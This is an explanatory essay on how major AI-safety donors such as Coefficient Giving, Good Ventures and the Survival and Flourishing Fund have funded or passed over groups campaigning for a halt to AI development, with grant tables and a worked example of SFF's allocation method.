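# How philanthropic funders have treated advocacy for halting AI development

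## What is halt advocacy, and who funds AI safety work?

Halt advocacy is protest, public campaigning, lobbying or policy drafting that aims to make governments stop the development of AI systems beyond some level of capability. This government-enforced stop, called a halt, can be national or international. A pause is a stop that its proponents intend to be temporary. Most people who campaign for either come from AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Like the rest of that field, they seek money mainly from a small number of very rich donors.

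### What a halt would do

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called for a pause in an open letter in March 2023. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

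The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Whether that amounts to a pause or a permanent ban depends on whether the consensus ever forms. Signatories can read it either way depending on how soon they expect consensus, which may partly explain why they include people as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Definitions of superintelligence also vary: the institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Bloomberg Government describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". Legislators would have to choose a definition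 and then a measurable proxy for capability, such as the computing power used in training.

Ordinary AI regulation assumes that companies will keep building more capable systems and sets conditions such as testing before release, incident reporting and liability for damage. A regulator generally has to find a fault in a particular system before holding it back. Under a halt, developers may not start building a system, and those who want to build it must show that it would be safe. This difference matters most if, as many halt advocates believe, the danger arises during training or internal use, before there is a product to inspect.

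In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 73% of American respondents supported robust regulation, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present unregulated course. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described the last figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since a respondent who only wants stricter rules, or has no opinion, also falls outside the 5%.

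The case for preferring a halt to more research is mostly about timing. Alignment is the problem of designing AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Pessimists think alignment is very hard, or doubt that anyone will solve it before dangerous systems exist. ControlAI, a British campaign group, argues that superintelligent AI could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to control it, and that human extinction could result if anyone develops it anywhere. If all three claims are true, more money for alignment research helps only if it speeds the work up enough to finish within a few years. A halt would instead allow more time for the work. The third claim also explains why so many advocates want a treaty, since a halt in one country would leave other countries free to build the same system.

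Many people who worry about AI reject the second step. They expect imperfect methods to be good enough for the first dangerous systems, or expect AI systems to do much of the remaining alignment work, so they think a halt would sacrifice a lot for a small gain. Others share the pessimism about alignment but doubt the politics, because a treaty that the United States or China will not sign would delay AI development very little. A halt also does not solve alignment by itself. Researchers would still have to do that work in the extra time, so halt advocacy and alignment research compete for budgets and staff more than they contradict each other.

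### The groups that ask for one

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI Global in the Netherlands in 2023. It coordinates volunteers and national chapters and receives grants through a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a separate organisation that holds protests and lobbies Congress. Stop AI, a group from the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Its members practise civil disobedience and have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

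The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is much older, and its staff spent most of two decades doing mathematical research on alignment before it turned to campaigning. In early 2024 its leaders announced that they thought such research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that they would prioritize policy and communications, with the goal of an international halt. Its president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made the case for a halt to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

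ControlAI tries to influence both legislators and the public. It says that it has drafted bills for the UK and the US, runs campaigns and makes videos, and that its American arm is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI was among the safety groups courting YouTube and TikTok creators last April, including the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. Some of these groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, while others want people to understand that time may be short.

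Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is a borderline case of halt advocacy. In public, its volunteers talk about safeguards, company liability and the 2028 presidential election. But its long-term goal is a halt, through a verifiable international agreement that would bar any company or country from developing superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, has been its director since August.

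### The donors

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises them and directs most of their giving. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away across all causes, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, more than $200 million came from other donors, over twice as much as in 2024.

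AI safety has quickly become one of Coefficient Giving's largest programmes. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports funding of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected total above $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026, Coefficient's staff committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient describes the funded work as technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field), without mentioning public campaigning.

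Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor and a founding engineer of Skype, is the other donor whom nearly every safety organisation approaches. He gives chiefly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants to him after a panel of evaluators has judged the applications. According to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026), the fund has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects. Tallinn reported $51 million in grants for 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), against a commitment of $42 million. He had set that commitment at 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a volatile cryptocurrency.

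The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a total of $34.33 million for the 2025 round. Judging by the work the 89 recipients describe on their websites, about $29.4 million of that went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and $0.2 million to other global catastrophic risks. The remaining $2.1 million or so went to a mix of causes, including longevity, fertility and forecasting. The AI figure is the midpoint of a range from $28.2 million to $30.6 million, because some recipients work on several causes.

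The table compares the two main sources. Its 2023 figures come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made the estimate for its own 2026 rounds.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $46m | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Tallinn and SFF | $30m | $51m (all causes) | $34m (all causes) | $20m–$40m expected |

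Coefficient gave about one and a half times as much as Tallinn in 2023 and about ten times as much in 2025. Some of that increase comes from a change of definition, since the 2023 survey counted research on advanced AI fairly narrowly and Coefficient's later figures include more. I doubt that definitions explain most of it, because Coefficient's figures doubled between 2024 and 2025 under a single definition, while Tallinn's giving stayed in the same range.

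The Future of Life Institute is a donor as well as an advocate. Tallinn helped found it, and in 2021 it received a gift of cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 combined. The *Overview* leaves the gift out of its chart of the field because it would be far larger than everything else in it.

The next tier is advisers and regranting funds, which pass on other people's money. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Manifund, a platform that publishes its grants and lets individual regrantors decide on them, moved about $6 million. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, with a median of $25,000 in the *Overview*'s data, and spent roughly $4.3 million on AI safety in 2023. Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, lets several donors split the cost of a project and defer to shared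 evaluators.

Individuals have sometimes mattered more than any of these funds. The *Overview* lists a $10 million donation from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. In 2021 MIRI received $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and $15.6 million from an anonymous crypto donor.

### How much of the money comes from one place

The best-known attempt to total this funding is by a critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher. Her newsletter, *AI Panic*, usually calls people who warn of extinction "AI doomers." Her October 2026 tally, *Nearly $3 Billion*, puts funding for what she calls the AI existential risk ecosystem at about $2.9 billion and attributes roughly 71% of it, or about $2.1 billion, to Coefficient Giving. The total combines grants already made with projected ones, so it is neither a yearly budget nor a record of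 money spent. Only a very small share of it can have gone to halt groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants table lists roughly $1.5 million for PauseAI Global in 2026, which would be about 0.05% of the total.

Her share for Coefficient still looks about right. Rough 2025 figures for seven funders whose totals are known (Coefficient, Longview, SFF, Macroscopic Ventures, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Manifund) add up to about $550 million. Coefficient accounts for about $400 million of that, or 73%, using a wider count of its public grants. The total counts some money twice, because Coefficient also supports projects through smaller funders. Projections for 2026 put Coefficient's share at a little over half, mostly because Longview and the new OpenAI Foundation expect to give hundreds of millions.

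Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited an earlier version of Weiss-Blatt's work, with a total of more than $1 billion, to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. The existence of a few large donors does not establish that. Her own newsletter has also carried the headline that the public "Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings" (shown in its Reletter directory entry). If that is right, the warnings can hardly have produced the distrust.

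A refusal does more damage to a group when funding is concentrated. If twenty donors of similar size shared the field, a group turned down by one could apply to another. When one donor supplies seven-tenths of the money, a group it turns down has to raise its whole budget from the remaining three-tenths, in competition with everyone else that donor declined. If it cannot, it closes or never starts. Refusals can have this effect because the groups depend on donors. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the kind of safety infrastructure his organisation pays for, such as the research group Redwood Research, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

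A refusal does not necessarily mean that the donor thinks badly of the work. Coefficient Giving expects to keep "saying no to many proposals, even good ones", and names staff time as its main constraint. Applicants who turn to SFF instead face heavy competition; Tallinn described its money in 2025 as "ridiculously contested".

The funders behind the other three-tenths are also less independent than a list of their names suggests. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. Lightcone Commons started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. In SFF's 2026 round, Moskovitz and Tallinn are both listed as sources for most of the grants. An applicant can therefore apply to four funders that share some of the same sources of money, although different evaluators may assess each application.

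Different donors' fortunes can also fall at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both "pretty leveraged into AI", and asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. New donors would not necessarily reduce that risk. Berger told Smith that wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that this money depends on the share prices of the companies whose systems the grantees examine.

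Campaign groups can ask the public for money, an option that technical laboratories mostly lack. Humans in Control wants small recurring gifts to widen its donor base, but it is still looking for large multi-year commitments to fund its staff and larger programmes.

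## How has Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, treated halt groups?

Coefficient Giving's best-documented dealings with a halt group are its grants to MIRI for mathematical research, made years before MIRI began to campaign for a halt. Coefficient has no known grants to PauseAI Global or PauseAI US. It is unclear whether this reflects a policy, because a group can go without a grant for reasons other than refusal. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from what Coefficient has funded and what its main funder, Good Ventures, stopped funding in 2024.

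### Grants to MIRI, 2016 to 2020

Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in 2016, with $500,000 for one year. MIRI told its supporters that the grant came with a strong chance of renewal but was "not a full endorsement". Staff explained their caution in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. They were not convinced that MIRI's approach was worth more than other research directions, and they found the quality of its results hard to judge. They also feared that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than they intended, because they had made few other grants in the field.

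Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to MIRI in October 2017, sooner than staff had expected, at two and a half times the yearly rate. The main reason was a review in which a highly regarded machine learning researcher praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Staff had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as enthusiastic. They remained sceptical on balance, but thought that research so unlike other safety work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". They had also made several more grants in the field by then, and worried less about what a large one to MIRI would signal.

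A committee set the amounts of the next two grants by pooling its members' judgments, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

| Awarded | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | one year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including a top-up that November | two years |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years |

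With a separate $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work, these grants come to just under $14.8 million.

The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had ever received. MIRI (2020) expected it and the second half of the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* puts the foundation's share at $6.2 million. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide the rest, but Open Philanthropy abandoned its partnership with him and other funders provided the money instead.

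Open Philanthropy made no known grant to MIRI after that one, which would have run out around the start of 2022. MIRI announced its change of direction about two years later, in early 2024, so the dates don't fit the idea that Open Philanthropy dropped it for campaigning. MIRI may not have needed a renewal in 2022, because it had received nearly $20 million in cryptocurrency from other donors the year before. The $14.8 million from Open Philanthropy also predates the change of direction, so it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was ever willing to fund halt advocacy.

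### How Coefficient decides

Coefficient's staff investigate applicants and recommend grants, and a donor, usually Good Ventures, pays. According to the forum discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024), staff in the earliest days sought approval by emailing Cari Tuna, and later gained a good deal of autonomy. By 2024 Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz were more involved again, and Alexander Berger, the chief executive, had warned that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views.

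Coefficient Giving's staff do not vote on grant recommendations. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance there, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that there is plenty of disagreement even among the AI-focused staff about which grants to recommend. By 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

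So in principle, a single enthusiastic grantmaker could do a lot for an unusual applicant. But the applicant also needs a donor willing to fund them, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the staff or the donor turned an application down. Before 2024, it was more likely to be the staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, recalled in a reply to Muehlhauser that Good Ventures had almost never rejected a recommendation.

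Habryka also suspects that the two judgments have since become hard to separate. Because staff have to stay in step with their main donor, he expects them to misjudge the value of work that affects the donor's reputation. Habryka was not a neutral observer, since Lightcone had lost its Good Ventures funding by then. Still, any adviser with one dominant client has the incentive he describes.

### What Good Ventures gave up in 2024

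In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that working on so many things had "stretched us too thin", and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt "more bought in" to. It stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

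Good Ventures did not name the sub-causes. Five months later, neither it nor Open Philanthropy had published a list (Tremlett, 2024, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*). Forum readers pieced together a partial list that included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates and the study of digital minds, meaning AI systems whose experiences might matter morally.

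The fullest account of the AI side came from Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who had just served as an evaluator in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round. Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, sorted the abandoned work into categories of his own:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- "post-alignment" causes, such as digital sentience and the regulation of explosive economic growth
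- the rationality community, including LessWrong, Lightcone and MIRI
- outreach to high-school students

Good Ventures gave no categories, and Todd's list does not include halt advocacy. His list does include MIRI, but as part of the rationality community, a network of mostly Californian organisations and websites concerned with how to reason well. That seems to be the right explanation. In replies under Berger's post, Moskovitz complained that rationalists welcomed people with fringe opinions so long as they were right about one unpopular thing, and he did not mention pauses or treaties. MIRI would probably have become ineligible even if it had stuck to mathematics.

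Todd also described work that Open Philanthropy was not funding, or not fully funding, for other reasons. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Other groups did not meet the staff's standard for funding, including most of those working on agent foundations, a kind of mathematical theory MIRI used to specialise in. The Center for AI Safety and its political arm were getting nothing from Open Philanthropy, although Todd credited them with some of the bigger successes in AI policy. Neither is a halt group, so a demand for a halt does not explain why they went unfunded.

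Moskovitz's replies give more detail about his limits as a donor than the announcement does. He wrote that he was constrained by "energy, attention, stress, political influence" rather than money. Grants used these up because he felt responsible for what the recipients did. Other people also held him responsible. In 2019 his foundation funded a group for unrelated work. Years later the group supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, and many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, although he had not voted for Boudin. He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker so that critics would direct their complaints elsewhere, but his team told him this was naive. He eventually withdrew from areas that combined low conviction with the "highest pain potential", knowing that he was probably giving up some valuable work. He added that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's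 judgment enough to defer to it.

Moskovitz found that each new area added to what he had to answer for, however many others there were. This contradicts what staff had assumed about MIRI in 2017, which was that a larger portfolio made each grant less conspicuous. If they were right, a funder giving away a billion dollars a year could support PauseAI and few people would read much into it. For a donor who feels as Moskovitz does, a protest group is an awkward grantee, because its volunteers act in public and he cannot know in advance what they will do. This is only an inference from how he spoke about others, as he did not say it about halt groups.

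People disagreed about how much the withdrawal mattered. Habryka thought it amounted to a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz answered that "broad strokes" were necessary because he could not know every grantee. Berger accepted that staff would lose a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants, but said that whether this part was "huge" was a judgment call. Todd guessed that organisations in the affected categories had had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the round he had helped to judge.

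Good Ventures has since reversed part of the decision. According to an update of 1 October 2025 under Berger's post, it would again support work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas case by case. The update did not mention the rationality community or halt advocacy.

### PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI

PauseAI US is the one halt group known to have approached Open Philanthropy and come away unhappy. Its founder, Holly Elmore, has complained of being strung along, which sounds more like delay than a formal refusal. She blamed sympathy for Anthropic, but her experience alone cannot establish that motive. Groups with quite different aims have had similar trouble. Habryka wrote in a comment on Berger's post that Lightcone waited six months before Open Philanthropy said it would fund only LessWrong, and that the funder had not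 asked how much Lightcone's other projects needed.

Open Philanthropy is not known to have refused PauseAI Global either. The group may never have applied, or staff may never have looked at it. Todd thought that Open Philanthropy, being large and short of staff, could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000. PauseAI Global fit that description in its first years. Some of Moskovitz's money reached the group in 2026 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the lack of a Coefficient grant does not mean that Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, refuses all support for halt groups.

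It is unclear whether Coefficient has funded ControlAI or Stop AI. Its public grants database would list any grant made to either group under the group's own name. If no grant is listed, the group may have been turned down or may never have applied, and another donor may still have given it money on Coefficient's advice.

Even a confirmed refusal would be weak evidence that Open Philanthropy objected to halt advocacy itself, because it turned down most of what it came across, as Muehlhauser noted in *lukeprog's Quick takes* in November 2024. Showing that a demand for a halt counts against an applicant would require comparing halt groups with successful applicants that were otherwise similar, which is difficult because hardly anyone else in AI safety organises protests.

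Not all staff are hostile to what halt groups say. In another post, written while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft, Muehlhauser, who helps decide on grants, gave his personal view that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should argue it "loudly and repeatedly". He considered a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, but thought public argument was only a small part of the work needed. He encouraged people to make the argument but did not offer them grants.

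Berger has instead emphasised both the benefits and the risks of AI. In November 2025 he and Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, published two posts on why it funds work "to both harness AI's benefits and mitigate its risks", as Open Philanthropy (2025) summarised them in its newsletter. A funder with both aims could still support a halt that applied only to superintelligence and left existing AI products alone. It would find it harder to support Stop AI's permanent ban, which would give up many of AI's benefits.

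### A new name, more donors and larger grants

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving later that month. By then Tuna and Moskovitz had been working to turn it into what Good Ventures' *In the News*, summarising a Forbes article, calls a "multi-donor vehicle". In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving tells applicants that the money may come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists. In an earlier version of the call, Open Philanthropy said that each of the other philanthropists gave far less to the issue than it did, and that they were typically interested in only "a narrow subset" of what it recommended.

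These donors might fund halt groups that Good Ventures won't. Staff have already turned to them for right-of-centre policy work, after Good Ventures indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of that work. Muehlhauser said his team regularly recommended such projects to other donors, and that millions and perhaps tens of millions of dollars were available but good proposals were lacking. Habryka disputed this. He knew of one or two such projects that had found money, and thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been slightly unhelpful to them.

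Moskovitz and Habryka also disagreed about how independent the other donors could be. Moskovitz said that he did not get in their way at all and would even be happy to leave the board. Habryka doubted that a new donor could ever be sure that staff were ignoring Good Ventures' reputation when they gave advice. The right-of-centre grants somewhat support Moskovitz's view, since staff recommended work that he had chosen not to fund. No halt group is known to have received money in this way, and one could do so only if a staff member wanted to recommend it.

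The money has gone overwhelmingly to research and to training people for it. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

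Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI work in Washington. Good Ventures supports the Horizon fellowships, which place people with technical knowledge in government. A programme called Project Tailwind looks for people, including employees of AI companies, who might found ambitious new safety organisations.

The largest of the new grants is $160 million for Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that started work in June 2026. Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and Coefficient is the only funder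 for now.

Resolution's staff largely share the halt groups' view of the danger. They believe that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and that companies are building it very fast, with far more money than the people trying to make it safe. But they want to respond by speeding up the safety work. They want AI systems to do part of the theoretical research on alignment, which they think has only recently become possible, while human researchers direct the work and test ideas in experiments. They also intend to look for "evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". Finding any would strengthen the halt groups' argument.

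The unconditional $108 million is about seven times everything that Open Philanthropy is known to have given MIRI, and about 70 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table lists for PauseAI Global in 2026. The second ratio overstates how much more highly funders regard Resolution, because Resolution has to buy computing power and pay salaries well above those of most nonprofits, while PauseAI Global relies heavily on volunteers and could not sensibly spend such a sum. But even one per cent of the $108 million, about $1.1 million, would be a very large grant for a protest group, so cost is unlikely to be why Coefficient has made no grant to PauseAI. The reason could be a shortage of staff time, Moskovitz's reluctance to answer for more grantees, or a judgment that the campaigning would not work.

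## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund decide, and what has it given halt groups?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has recommended about $3.2 million for halt groups since 2023, nearly all of it in its 2025 and 2026 main rounds, and almost all of that for MIRI and PauseAI Global. SFF's evaluators do not have to agree on a grant. A group can get a large grant even if most evaluators would give it nothing, as long as one evaluator rates it highly and the donor trusts that evaluator with enough money.

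### From application to grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because donors pay for the grants it recommends. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from Jaan Tallinn, which came through another nonprofit.

Organisations apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) through a form that is open all year, and a round takes six to eight months. By submitting the form, they also request a speculation grant, an early payment that people called speculators can approve before the main evaluation. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators, some of whom stay anonymous. SFF says speculators weigh its mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own view of what makes a strong application.

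A speculation grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the round. Recommenders, as SFF calls its evaluators, can add applications that lack a speculation grant, but rarely do. Over 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had one. That figure excludes applications that never reached evaluation, so it doesn't measure how many groups the speculators turn away.

Twelve recommenders judged applications in the 2025 round. Six sat on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of authority, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with people AI might leave behind. Applicants can flag a specialised track, but recommenders on any track may fund any eligible applicant. The panel changes from round to round. For a round in 2021, Tallinn looked for recommenders with a variety of perspectives and made the final selection partly at random.

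Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. The estimate normally falls as the grant grows, because an organisation spends its first money on its best plans. In 2021, recommenders described this decline as a curve, using three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. They then met, argued and revised their numbers until a deadline.

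Software turns the curves into grants by simulating how each recommender would allocate a share of the money, so SFF calls the method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". In the 2021 version, the software went through the recommenders in turn, placing $1,000 each time where that person's curves showed it would do the most good, given what the others had already placed. The donor also enters a curve for each recommender, showing how much he values deferring to that person as the amount grows. He can adjust the results at the end, and can also make grants that the process did not endorse.

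The donor's curves can matter as much as the recommenders' own. In 2025 SFF planned to distribute $2 million to $4 million through each specialised track. SFF reports that the three Freedom Track recommenders ended up directing $13.99 million and the three Fairness Track recommenders $1.8 million. An applicant favoured by only one recommender therefore also needs Tallinn to allocate a good deal of money to that recommender.

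SFF adds one artificial recommender, whose curves are the average of the other recommenders' curves. The artificial recommender directed $3.58 million in 2025, and it favours applicants whom many of the other recommenders rate fairly well.

Since 2025, applicants have been able to take some or all of their grant as a matching pledge, which the donor pays only as the recipient raises money elsewhere. The applicant chooses a deadline and a matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. At one-to-one, a $100,000 pledge pays out in full only if other donors give $100,000 by the deadline. SFF's software raises the evaluations of applicants who accept these terms, because it counts the good that the outside money would do. Matching suits an established campaign with many supporters, but a new group with no other donors could win a pledge and receive nothing.

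SFF set up a separate Initiative Committee in 2024, which makes grants on its own initiative and takes no applications. Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, lists the committee's members as Tallinn, SFF's advisers and two to five anonymous voters. SFF's grants table lists 28 of the committee's grants for 2024, totaling about $16.6 million. The largest was $4 million for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. None of the 28 went to a halt group.

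### A worked example

Suppose a donor gives six recommenders $1 million each to allocate. One of them, Anna, thinks a halt group is the best applicant in the round. She values its first dollar at 10 units of good and expects the value of each further dollar to fall steadily, reaching zero when the group has $1 million. If the group already has x million dollars, she values the next dollar at 10 − 10x.

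Anna's second choice is a policy institute. She values its first dollar at 6 and its next dollar at 6 − 5y once it has y million dollars, so the value reaches zero at $1.2 million. The other five recommenders value the halt group at nothing and spend their $5 million on applicants that Anna doesn't care about.

Anna's first $400,000 all goes to the halt group, because every dollar of it is worth more there than the institute's first dollar. At that point the next dollar is worth 6 at either group, and she has to keep the two values equal as she gives more. The value of the halt group's next dollar falls twice as fast as the institute's, so the institute gets two dollars for each further dollar the halt group gets.

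| Anna has spent | Halt group has | Policy institute has | Her next dollar is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 10 |
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 | 6 |
| $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 | 4 |

The halt group receives $600,000, a tenth of the round, although five of the six recommenders would have given it nothing. If the recommenders decided on each applicant by majority vote, it would get no money.

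Averaging the six opinions would probably produce the same result as the vote. The value of the halt group's first dollar would average 10 divided by 6, or about 1.7. If a dollar to other applicants is still worth more than that when the money runs out, the halt group gets nothing.

An applicant that everyone likes a little would do better under a majority vote than under the S-Process. Suppose all six recommenders value a research group's first dollar at 3, and each of them, like Anna, has better uses for all of their money. All six would vote that the group deserves funding, but the S-Process would give it nothing.

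A halt group gains much more from its first enthusiastic supporter on the panel than from a second or third. Suppose Ben, one of the other five, comes to share Anna's opinion of the halt group and has his own second choice, which he values as she values the institute. The halt group's grant rises only from $600,000 to $720,000, because Anna can see Ben's money arriving and moves some of hers to the institute.

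The example leaves out the averaged recommender, speculation grants and matching pledges. A real donor also does not trust every recommender equally, and he can change the result afterwards. Real recommenders talk to each other, so five sceptics might persuade Anna to lower her numbers before the deadline.

It also treats indifference and opposition alike. If the five think that protests would damage the cause, the simulation still lets Anna fund them. SFF allows recommenders to dissociate themselves publicly from a recommendation and adds an asterisk for each one who does, up to two, but the recommendation still stands. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, though at least two recommenders dissociated themselves from that recommendation.

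### Grants to halt groups, 2023 to 2026

MIRI counts as a halt group from early 2024, when it changed direction. The table below covers every round since the start of 2023 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants. Most of the totals come from the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*; the Initiative Committee's total is the sum of its listed grants.

| Round | Total | Halt groups |
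|---|---|---|
| 2023, first half | $21m | none |
| 2023, second half | $21.3m | none listed |
| 2024, main round | $19.9m | MIRI, $54,000 |
| 2024, chip hardware | $4.1m | none |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | $16.6m | none |
| 2025 | $34.9m | MIRI, up to $1,607,000 |
| 2026, main round | $63.6m | PauseAI Global, $1,497,000; PauseAI Deutschland, $38,000; Humans in Control, $23,000 |

These grants make up just under 2% of about $181 million. This share excludes research projects that MIRI hosts and a 2024 grant of $135,000 to a project called AGI Inherent Non-Safety. Judging by its name, that project argues that artificial general intelligence cannot be made safe, which could support the case for a halt without being a campaign for one.

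The total for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) late 2023 round includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme that had different recommenders and, according to SFF, the same largest donor, Tallinn. The grants that SFF lists for the round add up to only about $11.2 million, so its table appears to leave out Lightspeed's grants. PauseAI was also only months old in 2023, so its absence from the table is not surprising.

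The Future of Life Institute, which had published its pause letter in March 2023, gave about $1.5 million through SFF's second round that year. The money went to four organisations that do research or policy work, and none went to a halt group.

#### MIRI in 2024 and 2025

SFF and its donors gave MIRI $883,000 across two rounds in 2020, then no general support until 2024, after MIRI had changed direction. The 2024 grant was only $54,000, all of it from the Freedom Track, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The Main Track, the Fairness Track and the averaged recommender gave nothing.

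A year later, MIRI's recommendation was thirty times larger and came from almost the same source. The Freedom Track supplied $1,561,000 and the Main Track $46,000, while the Fairness Track and the averaged recommender again gave nothing. This is close to the worked example, since at most three people accounted for 97% of the money. One of them may have accounted for nearly all of it, but SFF does not publish figures for individual recommenders. No recommender publicly objected to either grant.

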